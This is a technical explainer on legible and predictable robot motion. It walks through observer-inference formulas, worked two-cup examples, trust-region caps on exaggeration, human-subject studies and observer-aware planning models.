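A robot has to exaggerate its motion more when the possible goals are closer together. If the cups are moved to (−0.5, 4) and (0.5, 4), an observer who has seen a quarter of the straight path gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 52%. Bending the path through (1, 1) now raises that to 65%, instead of 77%, and makes the path about 11% longer than the straight one. To get back to 77% at the same height, the hand would have to swing out to about (2.3, 1), making the path 49% longer than the straight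 one. When Dragan and Srinivasa ran their optimiser for 1,000 steps on a wide pair of goals and a close pair, it also bent the path further for the close pair.

Shrinking the whole scene also makes the goal harder to read, even though all the angles stay the same. If every distance in the original example is halved, the straight path gives 54% instead of 58%, and the bent path gives 65% instead of 77%. This happens because the formula uses differences in cost, and in a smaller scene a hand that has strayed towards the wrong cup needs less extra movement to reach the right one. Doubling λ, the inattention parameter, gives the same percentages. If the cups instead move nearer to the robot but stay two units apart, at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), the straight path becomes clearer, at 63%, because the directions to the cups differ more.

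The weight f(t) determines where along the path the robot exaggerates its motion. Dragan compares an exponentially decaying weight to the discount factor that planners use to make later rewards count for less. If nearly all the weight falls at the beginning, the robot signals immediately. A designer might want that for a partner who has to commit early, and a flatter weight for one who can keep adjusting.

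A third cup in the middle, at (0, 4), limits what motion can convey. If the middle cup is the goal, the hand can't lean away from one neighbour without leaning towards the other. If the hand moves straight ahead to (0, 1), the observer gives the middle cup a 35% probability. Swinging out to (1, 1) lowers this to 30% and raises the right-hand cup to 54%. The most legible path to the middle cup is therefore the most efficient one, but it isn't very legible, because the observer gives that cup only 47% even at (0, 3), three quarters of the way there. To be understood sooner, the robot would have to use something other than the shape of its path, unless the cups were rearranged.

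Optimising for legibility can move a robot closer to obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost that combines squared speed with a penalty for coming close to an obstacle. The most efficient path kept a comfortable distance, but as the optimiser ran, from ten steps up to 100,000, it moved the path much closer to the obstacle because moving that way distinguished the true goal from the other one. This happens partly because the penalty the hand has already accumulated near the obstacle is the same for both goals, so it cancels out of the formula with the rest of the cost so far. The cost function in the observer model describes what the observer expects, and it doesn't by itself keep the robot safe. Dragan's planner for cluttered scenes therefore adds a separate obstacle penalty to the quantity it optimises, and its designer has to decide how heavily to weight that penalty against legibility.

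### Local optima

Gradient ascent improves a path in small steps, so it may miss a better path that differs greatly from the starting one. Suppose a pillar stands in front of the robot and the starting path passes to its left. Small steps can reshape that path, but they can't easily move it through the pillar to the other side, even if passing on the right would be much clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths often led to different results when the planner also had to avoid obstacles.

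The problem can arise without obstacles too. With a quadratic cost, the probability of the true goal is a ratio of sums of bell-shaped curves, which can have several peaks. The most efficient path is a natural place to start the search, but a search that climbs from there may not reach the highest peak. Trying several starting paths and keeping the best result would help, but would take more computing.

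Yammanuru and colleagues keep the score and the straight starting path but replace gradient ascent with STOMP, an optimiser that tries random variations of a path. They use it partly because it is less likely to get stuck, and partly because their observers can each see only part of the robot's path, which makes the score change too abruptly for gradients to work.

### A score with no upper limit on strangeness

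The score itself has a flaw that would affect even a perfect optimiser. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that in some cases the optimised path becomes arbitrarily strange, and they proved this for two goals with the squared-speed cost. The proof follows from the push described above. At any finite position, both probabilities are greater than zero, and the difference in slopes always points from the wrong goal to the correct one. Shifting the path further in that direction therefore always raises the score, so the optimiser never reaches a best path and the path's cost grows without limit.

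The table shows this calculation for the two-cup scene. In each row, the hand passes through a point at height 1, further to the right than in the row before, then goes straight to the right-hand cup. The last column assumes that the hand passes this point one second into a four-second reach.

| Point on the path | Length of the path | Right cup, if cost is 2 × length | Right cup, if cost is half the squared speed |
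|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1) | 4.12 | 58% | 54% |
| (1, 1) | 4.41 | 77% | 66% |
| (3, 1) | 6.77 | 94% | 88% |
| (10, 1) | 19.54 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

With the squared-speed cost, the odds in favour of the right cup are exp(2x/3), where x is the hand's sideways position, so they grow without limit as the hand moves right. With path length as the cost, the probability of the right cup at this height also rises, but it levels off at about 98.2% because the cups are two units apart and the remaining distances to them can never differ by more than that.

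In the last row, the hand travels nearly five times as far as it needs to, and the modelled observer is almost certain that it is reaching for the right-hand cup. A real person would more likely wonder whether the robot was broken. The model can't represent that possibility, because it divides all of the observer's belief between the two cups. With the path-length cost, the detour through (10, 1) is less than a ten-trillionth as likely as the best path to the right cup, but that cup still gets nearly all the belief because the detour is even less likely for a hand reaching for the left one. Dragan describes what is missing as a "something else" hypothesis, the possibility that the robot isn't going for any of the goals. Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy keeps the inference formula and caps the cost of the path, a limit they call a trust region.

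## Is legible motion the same as predictable motion?

The detour through (10, 1) gets a nearly perfect belief out of the modelled observer, but nobody who already knew the robot's goal would expect it. People tend to assume that a robot moving as expected also makes its intentions clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that these are different properties and often conflict. The formal difference lies in the order of a conditional probability:

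Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal)

Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion so far)

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) still use this pair of probabilities in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They score predictability over the completed motion and legibility throughout it.

Bayes' rule connects the two. If the observer starts with no preference between two cups, then

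P(right cup | motion) = P(motion | right cup) ÷ [P(motion | right cup) + P(motion | left cup)]

Predictability depends only on how well the motion suits the cup the robot is reaching for, while legibility also depends on how well it would suit the other cup. If someone moves the left-hand cup to the far end of the table, a straight reach for the right-hand cup is just as predictable as before, but much more legible.

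The bent path through (1, 1) is more legible than the straight one but less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C), where C is the cost the observer expects the robot to minimise. C is 0.58 higher for the bent path, so an observer who knows the goal considers it only 0.56 times as likely as the straight one. An observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it sooner from the bent path.

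### When the two agree

If no other goal explains the efficient path, predictable motion is also legible. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at each end, four units away. With the same cost of 2 times the path length, an observer is 98% sure of the goal after the robot has moved one unit. Swerving through (1, 1) would lengthen the path without making the goal any clearer. The two ends of the hallway used by Goyal and colleagues were such a case. But even when the most predictable path is also the most legible, the goal can remain unclear, as with the middle cup of three.

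*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* gives a test for when a robot needs to leave the efficient path. A scene is ambiguous if, on that path, the true goal isn't more probable than every other goal by a chosen margin. With a margin of 30 percentage points, the two-cup scene is ambiguous a quarter of the way along, because the right-hand cup leads by only 16 points. In the corridor, the lead is 96 points after one unit. To reduce computation, the method replaces these probabilities with an ellipse around the robot and its goal. The robot moves legibly if another goal falls inside the ellipse and efficiently otherwise.

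### When they conflict

Legible and predictable motion conflict when the possible goals are close together, because the robot can then show which one it is heading for only by taking a path that suits that goal less well.

This can make legibility and predictability look like two points on one scale. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* ranks many curved paths to a target by their legibility and labels them from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). This scale is reasonable for two blocks side by side, where the straight path falls between curves that lean towards the wrong block and curves that lean away from it. It wouldn't work for the middle cup of three, where the straight path would rank as the most legible.

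### Where the task-optimal path belongs

The task-optimal path minimises the cost that the planner's designers wrote down, while the predictable path minimises C, the cost that observers expect the robot to minimise. The two paths are sure to coincide only if these costs are the same.

Suppose an arm's cost function measures motor effort, and moving the shoulder takes a lot of it. The reach that takes the least effort might raise the elbow and carry the hand round in an arc. Someone who expects hands to go straight to cups would find this odd, even though it is optimal under the cost function. If the arc bends towards the wrong cup, the motion is also illegible. A planner that optimises only the task therefore doesn't guarantee that its motion will be predictable or legible.

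Pagliarani and colleagues call the assumption of a shared cost convenient but restrictive. They propose using the motions people choose or endorse for the robot in a given situation to estimate what people expect. Because full demonstrations can be expensive or physically impractical, the robot can also learn from when people step in to correct it. The estimate multiplies a motion's likelihood among the demonstrations by the probability that nobody would interrupt it. It is only a proxy, since a person might let a strange motion continue because it looks harmless.

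### Testing the conflict on people

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 paper reports an experiment with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated dot, the robot HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't follow the gaze. Each character had two motions, one scoring higher on predictability and the other on legibility. HERB's two motions differed only slightly in legibility score, at 0.67 against 0.63.

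One set of participants knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, watched both motions, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. They rated the predictable motion 0.8 points higher on average. A different set had to guess the goal, each watching one video and stopping it as soon as they thought they knew where the hand was going. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible motion averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while guessing at random moments would average 2.5.

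Both results fit the theory, but the effects were small. In each case, the choice of motion accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's responses (eta squared = 0.02).

The results also differed between characters in ways the averages don't show, and only the dot clearly showed the full conflict between legibility and predictability. Legible motion clearly helped viewers of the dot and HERB, but it helped viewers of the human less. Viewers of the human were usually right but took longer to answer, perhaps because people have such firm expectations about human movement that a small oddity makes them hesitate. Viewers expected the straight reach more than the curved one from the dot and the human, but they expected the curved reach from HERB at least as much.

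The participants' drawings help to explain HERB's result. For the dot and the human, people mostly drew straight lines. For HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew something closer to the legible curve. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five local people without technical backgrounds what they would expect HERB to do, and got five different answers:

- One expected the hand to come in from the right because it was too big and would otherwise knock over the other object.
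- One also expected it to come from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- One thought HERB would move one joint at a time, so that its hand would travel along two straight segments.
- One expected it to grasp the bottle from above.
- One thought it would push against the other object for support.

Five interviews can't show how common each expectation is, but together with the drawings they suggest that the assumed cost function was wrong for many viewers. If someone expects HERB to swing out to the right, the curved reach can be both legible and predictable for that person. Whether legibility and predictability conflict therefore depends on what the observer expects of this particular robot, not just on the scene. Those expectations may also change once people work with the robot and come to see its legible motion as normal.

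### Explicable behaviour and t-predictable plans

In a longer task, an observer can know the robot's goal but be unsure of the order of its actions or whether it is working properly. Researchers in task planning, which deals with sequences of actions rather than the shape of a path, have introduced two more concepts for these cases.

| Notion | What the observer has to go on | What the observer infers |
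|---|---|---|
| Predictable motion | The goal | The motion |
| Legible motion | The possible goals and the motion so far | The goal |
| Explicable behaviour | One or more ideas of what the robot is like, and its behaviour | Whether the behaviour fits any of them |
| t-predictable plan | The goal and the first t actions | The remaining actions |

Behaviour is explicable when it fits the observer's idea of the robot. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) give the example of a robot that can darken a room by adjusting the blinds, switching off the lights or breaking the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but a person who doesn't know about that trouble would be baffled. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the robot minimise the cost of its plan plus a weight times the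 plan's distance from the one the person expects.

Since the robot can't look up what the person expects, it learns from examples in which people label each action with the task it seems to serve. If a rover on a grid returns for no visible reason to the square it just left, people leave that action unlabelled, and it counts as inexplicable.

The two fields use these terms inconsistently. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define an explicable plan as one close to what an observer expects given a known goal, which is nearly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictable motion. They reserve "predictable" for a plan that leaves little doubt about how it will continue, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) does the same. In this sense, a plan can be explicable without being predictable, or predictable without being explicable. If two routes are equally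 short, both are explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take. A robot may also take a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The observer may soon see where that route leads and still not understand why the robot chose it.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, put explicability and legibility into one calculation. They add a form of the missing "something else" hypothesis, which covers a robot that has malfunctioned or that the observer doesn't understand. Under this hypothesis, every behaviour has the same small probability. Explicability is the total probability of all the other hypotheses. A straight reach between two close cups is fully explicable, because either cup would account for it, but it doesn't reveal which cup the robot is reaching for.

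In the two-cup scene, the extra hypothesis keeps the score from rising as detours get larger and larger. Suppose the observer initially gives it a probability of 5%, and that under it any movement is a thousandth as likely as a perfectly efficient movement would be under a known goal (both numbers are invented). If the hand swings out to (3, 1), the observer is 92% sure of the right-hand cup. This falls to 64% at (4, 1) and 6% at (5, 1), because by then the observer has almost stopped believing that either cup explains the movement.

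Plans that make their own continuation clear are the subject of Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*. They define a plan's t-predictability as the probability that an observer who knows the overall goal and has seen the first t actions will correctly infer the rest:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions)

When t is zero, this is ordinary predictability. In their example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, the only sensible continuation is 2, 3, 4, 5.

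Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two lowest-cost ways to finish have costs of 10.0 and 10.2 after a start at target 5, and 10.5 and 14.0 after a start at target 1. If every other ending has too high a cost to matter, the exponential rule gives the lowest-cost ending a probability of 55% in the first case and 97% in the second. Dragan notes that the robot may deliberately depart from the best plan to make its ending more predictable.

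A legible reach conveys a fixed goal, but a t-predictable planner can also change the plan's ending to one that is easy to anticipate. When planning motion, a robot might likewise choose a narrow passage over a wide one because the narrow one leaves fewer plausible ways to continue.

Guessing a whole remaining sequence makes less sense if actions can have random results. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) therefore have the observer guess only the next action or state, and they penalise the robot at each step by the probability that the guess is wrong.

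Fisac and colleagues tested their planners online with 200 people, who saw none, one or two of a robot's stops and then predicted the rest. People's success rates correlated with the model's predictions at 0.87. With no stops shown, people predicted the shortest route best. After seeing one stop, they did best with the planner designed for one observed stop. The researchers had picked layouts where the formula predicted a large gain, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an average layout.

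In a second study, 14 people steered a small robot by phone to jam sensors before an autonomous robot reached them, so they had to work out its route in advance. They succeeded more often when the autonomous robot's first stop revealed the rest of its route, and 12 of the 14 preferred that version to the efficient one.

The planner designed for two visible stops was less popular. Online participants who had seen both stops predicted its route better than they predicted the shortest route, but they didn't clearly prefer it to the planner designed for one stop, and some complained of its "weird starting points". Its first two moves made the later ones clear but were hard to understand. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a planner would do better to weigh several values of t together, so that its opening moves also make some sense to observers.

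## Does exaggerated motion help people, and when does it confuse them?

The trust region keeps a planner from exaggerating without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot look for the most legible path only among those whose cost stays at or below a cap, β:

maximise legibility(path), subject to C(path) ≤ β

C is again the cost that the observer expects the robot to minimise, so the cap limits how unexpected the motion can become. It keeps the planner away from very odd paths, where people may stop comparing the possible goals and the inference formula is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't correct the formula itself.

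In the two-cup scene, where cost is twice the path length, the straight path to the right-hand cup has a cost of about 8.2. A cap at that level allows no exaggeration. A cap of 10 lets the hand swing out to about (1.65, 1), where the modelled observer is 87% sure of the right-hand cup. The detour through (3, 1) would raise this to 94%, but its cost of 13.5 exceeds the cap.

While the path's cost is below the cap, the optimiser works as before. Once the cost reaches the cap, the optimiser removes the part of each step that would raise it, so the path can still change shape but its cost can't increase.

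### How much exaggeration is enough?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited people online to test seven levels of the cap. The lowest level allowed only the most efficient path, and the others were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person watched one video of a simulated dot, slowed down to last 28 seconds, and stopped it when they recognised the goal. The scoring rewarded early correct answers, as in the 432-person experiment.

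Across the 297 usable responses, exaggerated motion scored higher than the efficient path at every cap from 20 upwards, and the average score was highest at a cap of 40. The size of the cap accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times the share that the choice of motion accounted for in the 432-person experiment.

Raising the cap beyond 40 brought no further gain. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that scores would fall once the motion became too strange, but they found no significant drop even at 320. The distribution of the scores suggests why, since with the largest caps people tended either to stop the video very early or to wait until the end. A path with a huge detour probably starts so clearly to one side that a quick viewer can guess the goal before the motion turns strange, so the score can't measure how confusing the middle of the path is.

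In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the efficient path, the path with a cap of 40 or the most extreme path, with a cap of 320. They then named the goal and rated their confidence. People who saw the most extreme path were less confident than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither goal.

These results support having a cap but don't establish what it should be. The value of 40 applies only to that scene's cost function, distances and timing. Each level was also double the previous one, so the best cap could be well above or below 40. Dragan and Srinivasa list the choice of β as an open problem and suggest learning it from the user or basing it on how ambiguous the efficient path is. They also think that legible human movement would need a smaller cap. The planner in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion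 with Diffusion Models* lets a designer adjust legibility smoothly, which would make it easier to search for the right amount, but its evaluation used only simulated reaching and no human observers.

### Working beside a real arm

In the 2015 tea-order experiment, people had to act on their guesses, while viewers of a video only have to guess. Dragan and colleagues had 18 participants each work with the robot three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion. The order varied between participants, and the researchers described the motions only as three "programs". All the motions lasted equally long, so people couldn't do better with one just because the robot moved faster or slower.

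The main measure was coordination time, the time from when the robot started moving until the person named the right cup or began reaching for its ingredients. The timed results below come from the ambiguous third order, while the ratings cover the whole task.

| Measure | Predictable compared with functional | Legible compared with predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination time | Shorter | 33% shorter |
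| Total task time | Shorter | Slightly shorter, but not significantly |
| Ratings of fluency, trust and similar qualities | Higher | Mostly slightly higher, but not significantly |
| Choice of the fastest, easiest and preferred program | Slightly better, borderline | Better |

Seventeen of the 18 participants understood the robot sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 12 preferred legible motion overall. It shortened coordination time but didn't clearly shorten total time, because people took slightly longer to gather the ingredients. In videos of the sessions, some participants identified the cup early, started on the order, and then looked back at the robot to check. They might check less after a few days with the same robot, but the experiment was too short to test this. Legible motion had no advantage on the first order, where the cups stood well apart.

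The main problem with functional motion was coordination. Participants didn't complain much about feeling unsafe, and many worked while the arm was still twisting. One called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. Others read intentions into the random path, describing the robot as searching for a cup or playing a trick on them.

The gap between functional and predictable motion is large partly because of how the experiment was designed. The functional planner searches at random, so its paths vary from run to run. Dragan and colleagues generated several paths for each reach and used the least legible one, to study what happens when such a planner produces a misleading path by accident. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much trouble a typical functional path would cause. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between predictable and legible motion.

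The ratings have a different weakness. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, although it was less efficient. Their ratings of how expected and how clear a motion was were strongly correlated (0.91). Some described the efficient reach as inefficient, or wrongly said that it had started towards the other cup. Dragan and colleagues concluded that people were rationalising, so that whichever motion made their job easier came to seem natural.

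As a check, 16 people watched the same motions online without any job to do. This time, they chose the predictable motion as the better match for what they had imagined about 70% of the time. Questionnaires given after a shared task may therefore understate how surprising legible motion is to someone only passing by. But for a partner, the surprise may matter less than the cost function implies. The coordination times are more reliable evidence than either set of ratings, because they record when people acted.

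### Do people exaggerate for one another?

If exaggeration is a natural way to show intent, people should use it themselves. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles five centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and pretended to work on a laptop. In the other, he watched, and participants had to make their target as clear as possible through their movement, without pointing, speaking or using their gaze.

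Participants hardly exaggerated their paths, except in a few cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. Their reaches took longer, an average of 750 milliseconds instead of 650. They also opened their hand to its widest earlier, 59% of the way through the reach instead of 71%. The grasp changed in 103 of 224 comparisons between the two conditions. Most people took the nearer bottle from the front or side and the further one from the top or the opposite side, so the shape of the hand showed which bottle they were reaching for.

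The camera could reveal only obvious detours of about 15 centimetres, so the experiment could have missed smaller exaggerations. Kebüde and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with better tracking had found deviations of at most 1.6 centimetres. In a pilot with five other people, the two who already knew the research moved much like a legible robot, which suggests that people can learn large exaggeration from robotics papers.

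The second experiment tested the same cues on 30 viewers. They watched a simulated arm from across a table and stopped each video when they were ready to guess the arm's target. The 96 videos covered every combination of four cues: a slower reach, an early opening of the hand, an exaggerated path and a changed grasp. The score was the fraction of the video that had played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better.

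With no cues, the average score was 0.53 (lower is better). Exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.63. Across all the videos, a slower reach and a changed grasp each helped, although neither was clearly better than no cue when it appeared alone. Together they lowered the score to 0.46. Opening the hand early made no difference, perhaps because it shows that the arm is about to grasp something but not which bottle.

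The harm from exaggeration depended on the grasp, so this result contradicts the tea-order result less directly than it seems to. The table shows the scores that Kebüde and colleagues report for each combination, averaged over the other two cues.

| | No exaggeration | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grasp | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Changed grasp | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Exaggeration did harm when the hand then took the bottle with an ordinary grasp. When the grasp changed too, exaggeration made little difference or helped slightly, and the best score, 0.44, came from using all four cues. The principle of rational action may explain this. A hand has a reason to swing wide if it is going to take the bottle from the far side, but the detour has no visible purpose if the hand then grasps the bottle from the front.

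### Why might the results differ?

The two research groups meant different things by "exaggeration". Dragan and colleagues optimised their paths for the legibility score. Kebüde and colleagues took points and timings from one of their human participants and fitted a smooth curve through them. The detour always went sideways, away from the other bottle. The method included no check that the detour was the right size or that it made the other bottle a less likely target, so the detour may have been a poor example of legible motion.

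Kebüde and colleagues suspect that showing the motion on a screen affected their result. Viewers saw it from a single viewpoint and couldn't judge depth well, so a sideways swing could have been hard to interpret, especially when one bottle stood behind the other. Participants in the tea-order study sat with a real robot and could judge where its hand was in space. But video can't be the whole explanation, because exaggeration also helped people who watched the dot and HERB in Dragan and Srinivasa's online experiments.

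Straight motion can also be clearer than a curve if the hand gives a second cue. Zhao, Shome and colleagues had people predict the target of a Baxter robot's arm, and found that a straight hand path was more legible when the hand also pointed at the target. A planner that uses only the hand's position would miss this option.

The experiments also differ in whether anyone needed the information. In the bottle experiment, the observer gave no feedback and had no task that depended on the reach. Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals*, review experiments in which one person knows the target and a partner has to infer it from that person's movement. People in those experiments exaggerate the height of their movements to distinguish the targets, and their partners use this to coordinate with them.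 So people seem to exaggerate when a partner depends on it, and Kebüde and colleagues' request to be clear may not have created the same need.

### What can timing convey?

The 2018 study may overstate the benefit of slower motion, because its score was the time of the viewer's guess divided by the length of the video, with lower scores being better. A guess after one second scores 0.50 in a two-second video but 0.43 in a 2.3-second video. A slower reach can therefore improve the score even if the viewer decides no sooner. The robot also slowed down for whichever bottle it was reaching for, so viewers couldn't identify the target from the slowness, though it may have given them more time to look.

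Speed can reveal a goal when different goals call for different speeds. Dockendorff and colleagues showed people online an animation of a box that slid to a halfway point and then on to a hidden target, either near or far. Viewers took a faster first movement as a sign that the target was the far one. People also naturally move faster when reaching for distant targets. Speed would be little help in distinguishing between two cups at equal distances.

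Other timing cues change what people think of a robot without revealing its goal. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) used a board game in which players want to lose some pieces and protect others. Many players paused longer before lifting a piece when asked to show that they wanted it captured. Ten viewers then watched a robot arm move a piece along a fixed path with varied timing. A longer pause before lifting made the robot seem more intelligent, which wasn't what the players had meant by it.

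The viewers didn't have to guess a goal. The evidence for even these impressions is also thin. The study compared seven ratings across six changes of timing, for a total of 42 comparisons. At the paper's loosest significance threshold, chance alone would produce about four apparent effects, and the paper reports five for the physical robot. The effects on how lifelike and intelligent the robot seemed were weaker still on video.

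Timing also matters when a person takes something from a moving robot. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), people used a hand-held tool to pick up a peg that a robot was carrying. They moved more slowly and picked it up less successfully when the robot turned the peg to its final angle late in the movement rather than early or throughout. They also brought the tool closer to the peg before the pickup when the robot used smooth, human-like speeds instead of constant acceleration. As with a legible reach, people did better when they got the information early enough to use it.

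### What have later arm experiments found?

The closest recent parallel to the trust-region study comes from shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a game controller while the robot guesses the target and helps. If the robot helps by the most direct route and two objects stand close together, the person can't tell which one it has guessed. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the robot's share of the movement reveal its guess. At each instant, the robot compares how likely a movement would be for the guessed target and for the target most easily confused with it. It balances this difference against progress towards the guessed target.

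Twenty people tried three strengths of this signal in a simulation that paused halfway so they could answer questions. The targets were so close together that, with no signal, people named the robot's guess correctly in 54% of trials, little better than chance. A medium signal raised this to 96% and a strong one to 99%. People found the strong signal more intuitive than the medium one, though some thought it too assertive, and they rated the collaboration about equally, at 6.95 and 7.00 out of ten. As with the cap on cost, moderate exaggeration gave nearly all the benefit.

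On a real arm, 15 people used 27% less effort on the controls with legible help, but each reach took 12% longer, about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. This delay couldn't appear in the tea-order study because all its motions lasted equally long, so the hand moved faster on longer paths. Liu and colleagues used an arm with a low speed limit, so detours took extra time. They also limited the robot to directions within a cone around the direct route, which limits how strange the motion can be, much as a trust region does. They didn't test what happens when the robot infers the wrong target with high confidence, and suggest that a clear, forceful movement could then be harder for the person to ignore.

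Legible motion becomes much harder to read when there are many possible targets. In *Through the Clutter* (2025), Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach among five well-spaced objects or 20 crowded ones. The robots paused along the way so that people could rank their guesses about the target. One planner kept the hand high, then dropped it onto the target. The other drew the hand towards the target while pushing it away from everything else. The two did about equally well with five objects, and both did significantly worse with 20, though the second kept people's guesses closer to the right object.

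When asked what would help, participants said that sharp turns confused them, and many recommended smoother motion or straight lines. They may have been right, but the experiment can't confirm it because neither planner simply took the efficient path. When many objects are close together, bending the path away from one often brings it closer to another, as with the middle cup of three.

A clearer path also does little to help people who don't act on it early. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a real arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. When they thought it was about to fail, they pushed it onto the right course. Whether the path was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading made no significant difference to how accurately they judged whether the arm was about to fail. The study had only ten people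 in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The timing of the corrections suggests a further reason. With legible motion, people first corrected a robot that was usually right after the arm had covered about 84% of its path on average, and one that was usually wrong after about 96%. By then the goal is clear from almost any path. The robot's mistakes also made its early motion harder to interpret. In half of its planned failures it was heading for no hole at all, so the supervisors had good reason to consider that it might be heading for neither goal, and a detour could have looked like the start of a mistake.

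## How do robots plan legibly in larger and more complex tasks?

The legibility formula requires the lowest remaining cost to every possible goal at every moment of a movement. Among obstacles, the planner usually must solve a separate planning problem for each goal from each position the hand might pass through. Dividing each joint angle of a seven-joint arm into ten steps already gives ten million configurations. A long task such as stacking blocks has no smooth path for gradient ascent to adjust. Goyal and colleagues limit the problem for their hallway robot by planning only a short way ahead. Other researchers have changed how the planner represents the task, where its candidate motions come from, or how it approximates the observer.

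### Rewarding a robot for what an observer believes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task made up of separate decisions. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action moves the task from one state to another, and the reward for each step. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, that maximises the expected total reward.

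Miura and Zilberstein extend this to an observer-aware MDP. They add a list of types, the possible facts about the robot that the observer is trying to infer, such as its goal or whether it can lift a certain block. They also add a function that gives the observer's belief about the type after any sequence of states and actions. The reward can then depend on that belief.

For the belief function, they mostly use the inverse-planning model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested on people. For a task made up of separate actions, it takes this form:

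P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action, goal))

new belief in goal ∝ P(action | state, goal) × old belief in goal

Q is the highest total reward the robot can still earn for that goal if it takes the action, and β sets how reliably the observer expects the robot to choose well. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes, a robot heading for goal A moves south with a probability of about 0.08, and one heading for goal B with a probability of about 0.05. An observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely and saw the robot move south would give A a probability of 62%.

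A small grid shows how a planner can use this. Suppose the grid has three rows and three columns, and the robot starts in the middle of the bottom row. Goal A is in the top left corner and goal B in the top right. Each move costs 1, β is 1, and the robot is going to A. From the start, moving left or up leaves it two moves from A, while moving right leaves it four moves away. The observer therefore expects a robot going to A to move left 47% of the time, up 47% and right 6%. For B, the figures for left and right swap. The robot has three equally short routes to A:

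| Route | Belief in A after one move | Belief in A after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Left, up, up | 88% | 93% |
| Up, left, up | 50% | 88% |
| Up, up, left | 50% | 50% |

A task-optimal planner has no reason to prefer any of the routes. If the reward also subtracts the probability that the observer gives to B after each of these moves, the routes lose 0.19, 0.62 and 1.00, so the planner goes left first without giving up any task reward. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, however, the robot has to make a detour to the south to show that it isn't going to B. The detour shrinks when they add a type for a robot that moves at random, because wandering off makes that type more believable.

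In the observer-aware model, the routes that begin "left, up" and "up, left" reach the same cell but leave the observer with different beliefs. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula would give the same belief for both. The observer-aware model is harder to solve than an ordinary MDP because it needs a value for each combination of state and belief, not just for each state.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that legible planning is PSPACE-complete when the observer follows Bayes' rule, which means no fast general method is known. Their exact search exceeded its limit of one hour or 2 GB of memory on the legible maze and on one problem with a car at a crosswalk. A search that samples possible futures at random did better, and improved on the task-optimal policy in every problem that involved legibility. In one of these, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The efficient first move,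 taking the S off the stack, suits both words. The legible robot first puts the R on the A, which makes RAMS more work to spell.

The observer model needs a solution to the ordinary task for every goal before the search can begin, and the reported running times exclude the time to compute these solutions. The original obstacle therefore remains, although the robot only has to deal with it once, in advance.

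### Cheaper versions of the same idea

A planner can save computation by rounding the belief. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) divide the possible beliefs into a regular grid, so the planner needs values for only a limited number of them.

A more drastic simplification is to ignore the history. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a reward that depends only on how strongly the present action, in the present state, indicates the true goal, so standard MDP methods can solve the problem. In the small grid, a robot in the bottom left corner that moves up is rewarded as if the observer were 64% confident that its goal is A, although an observer who remembered the earlier move to the left would be 93% confident.

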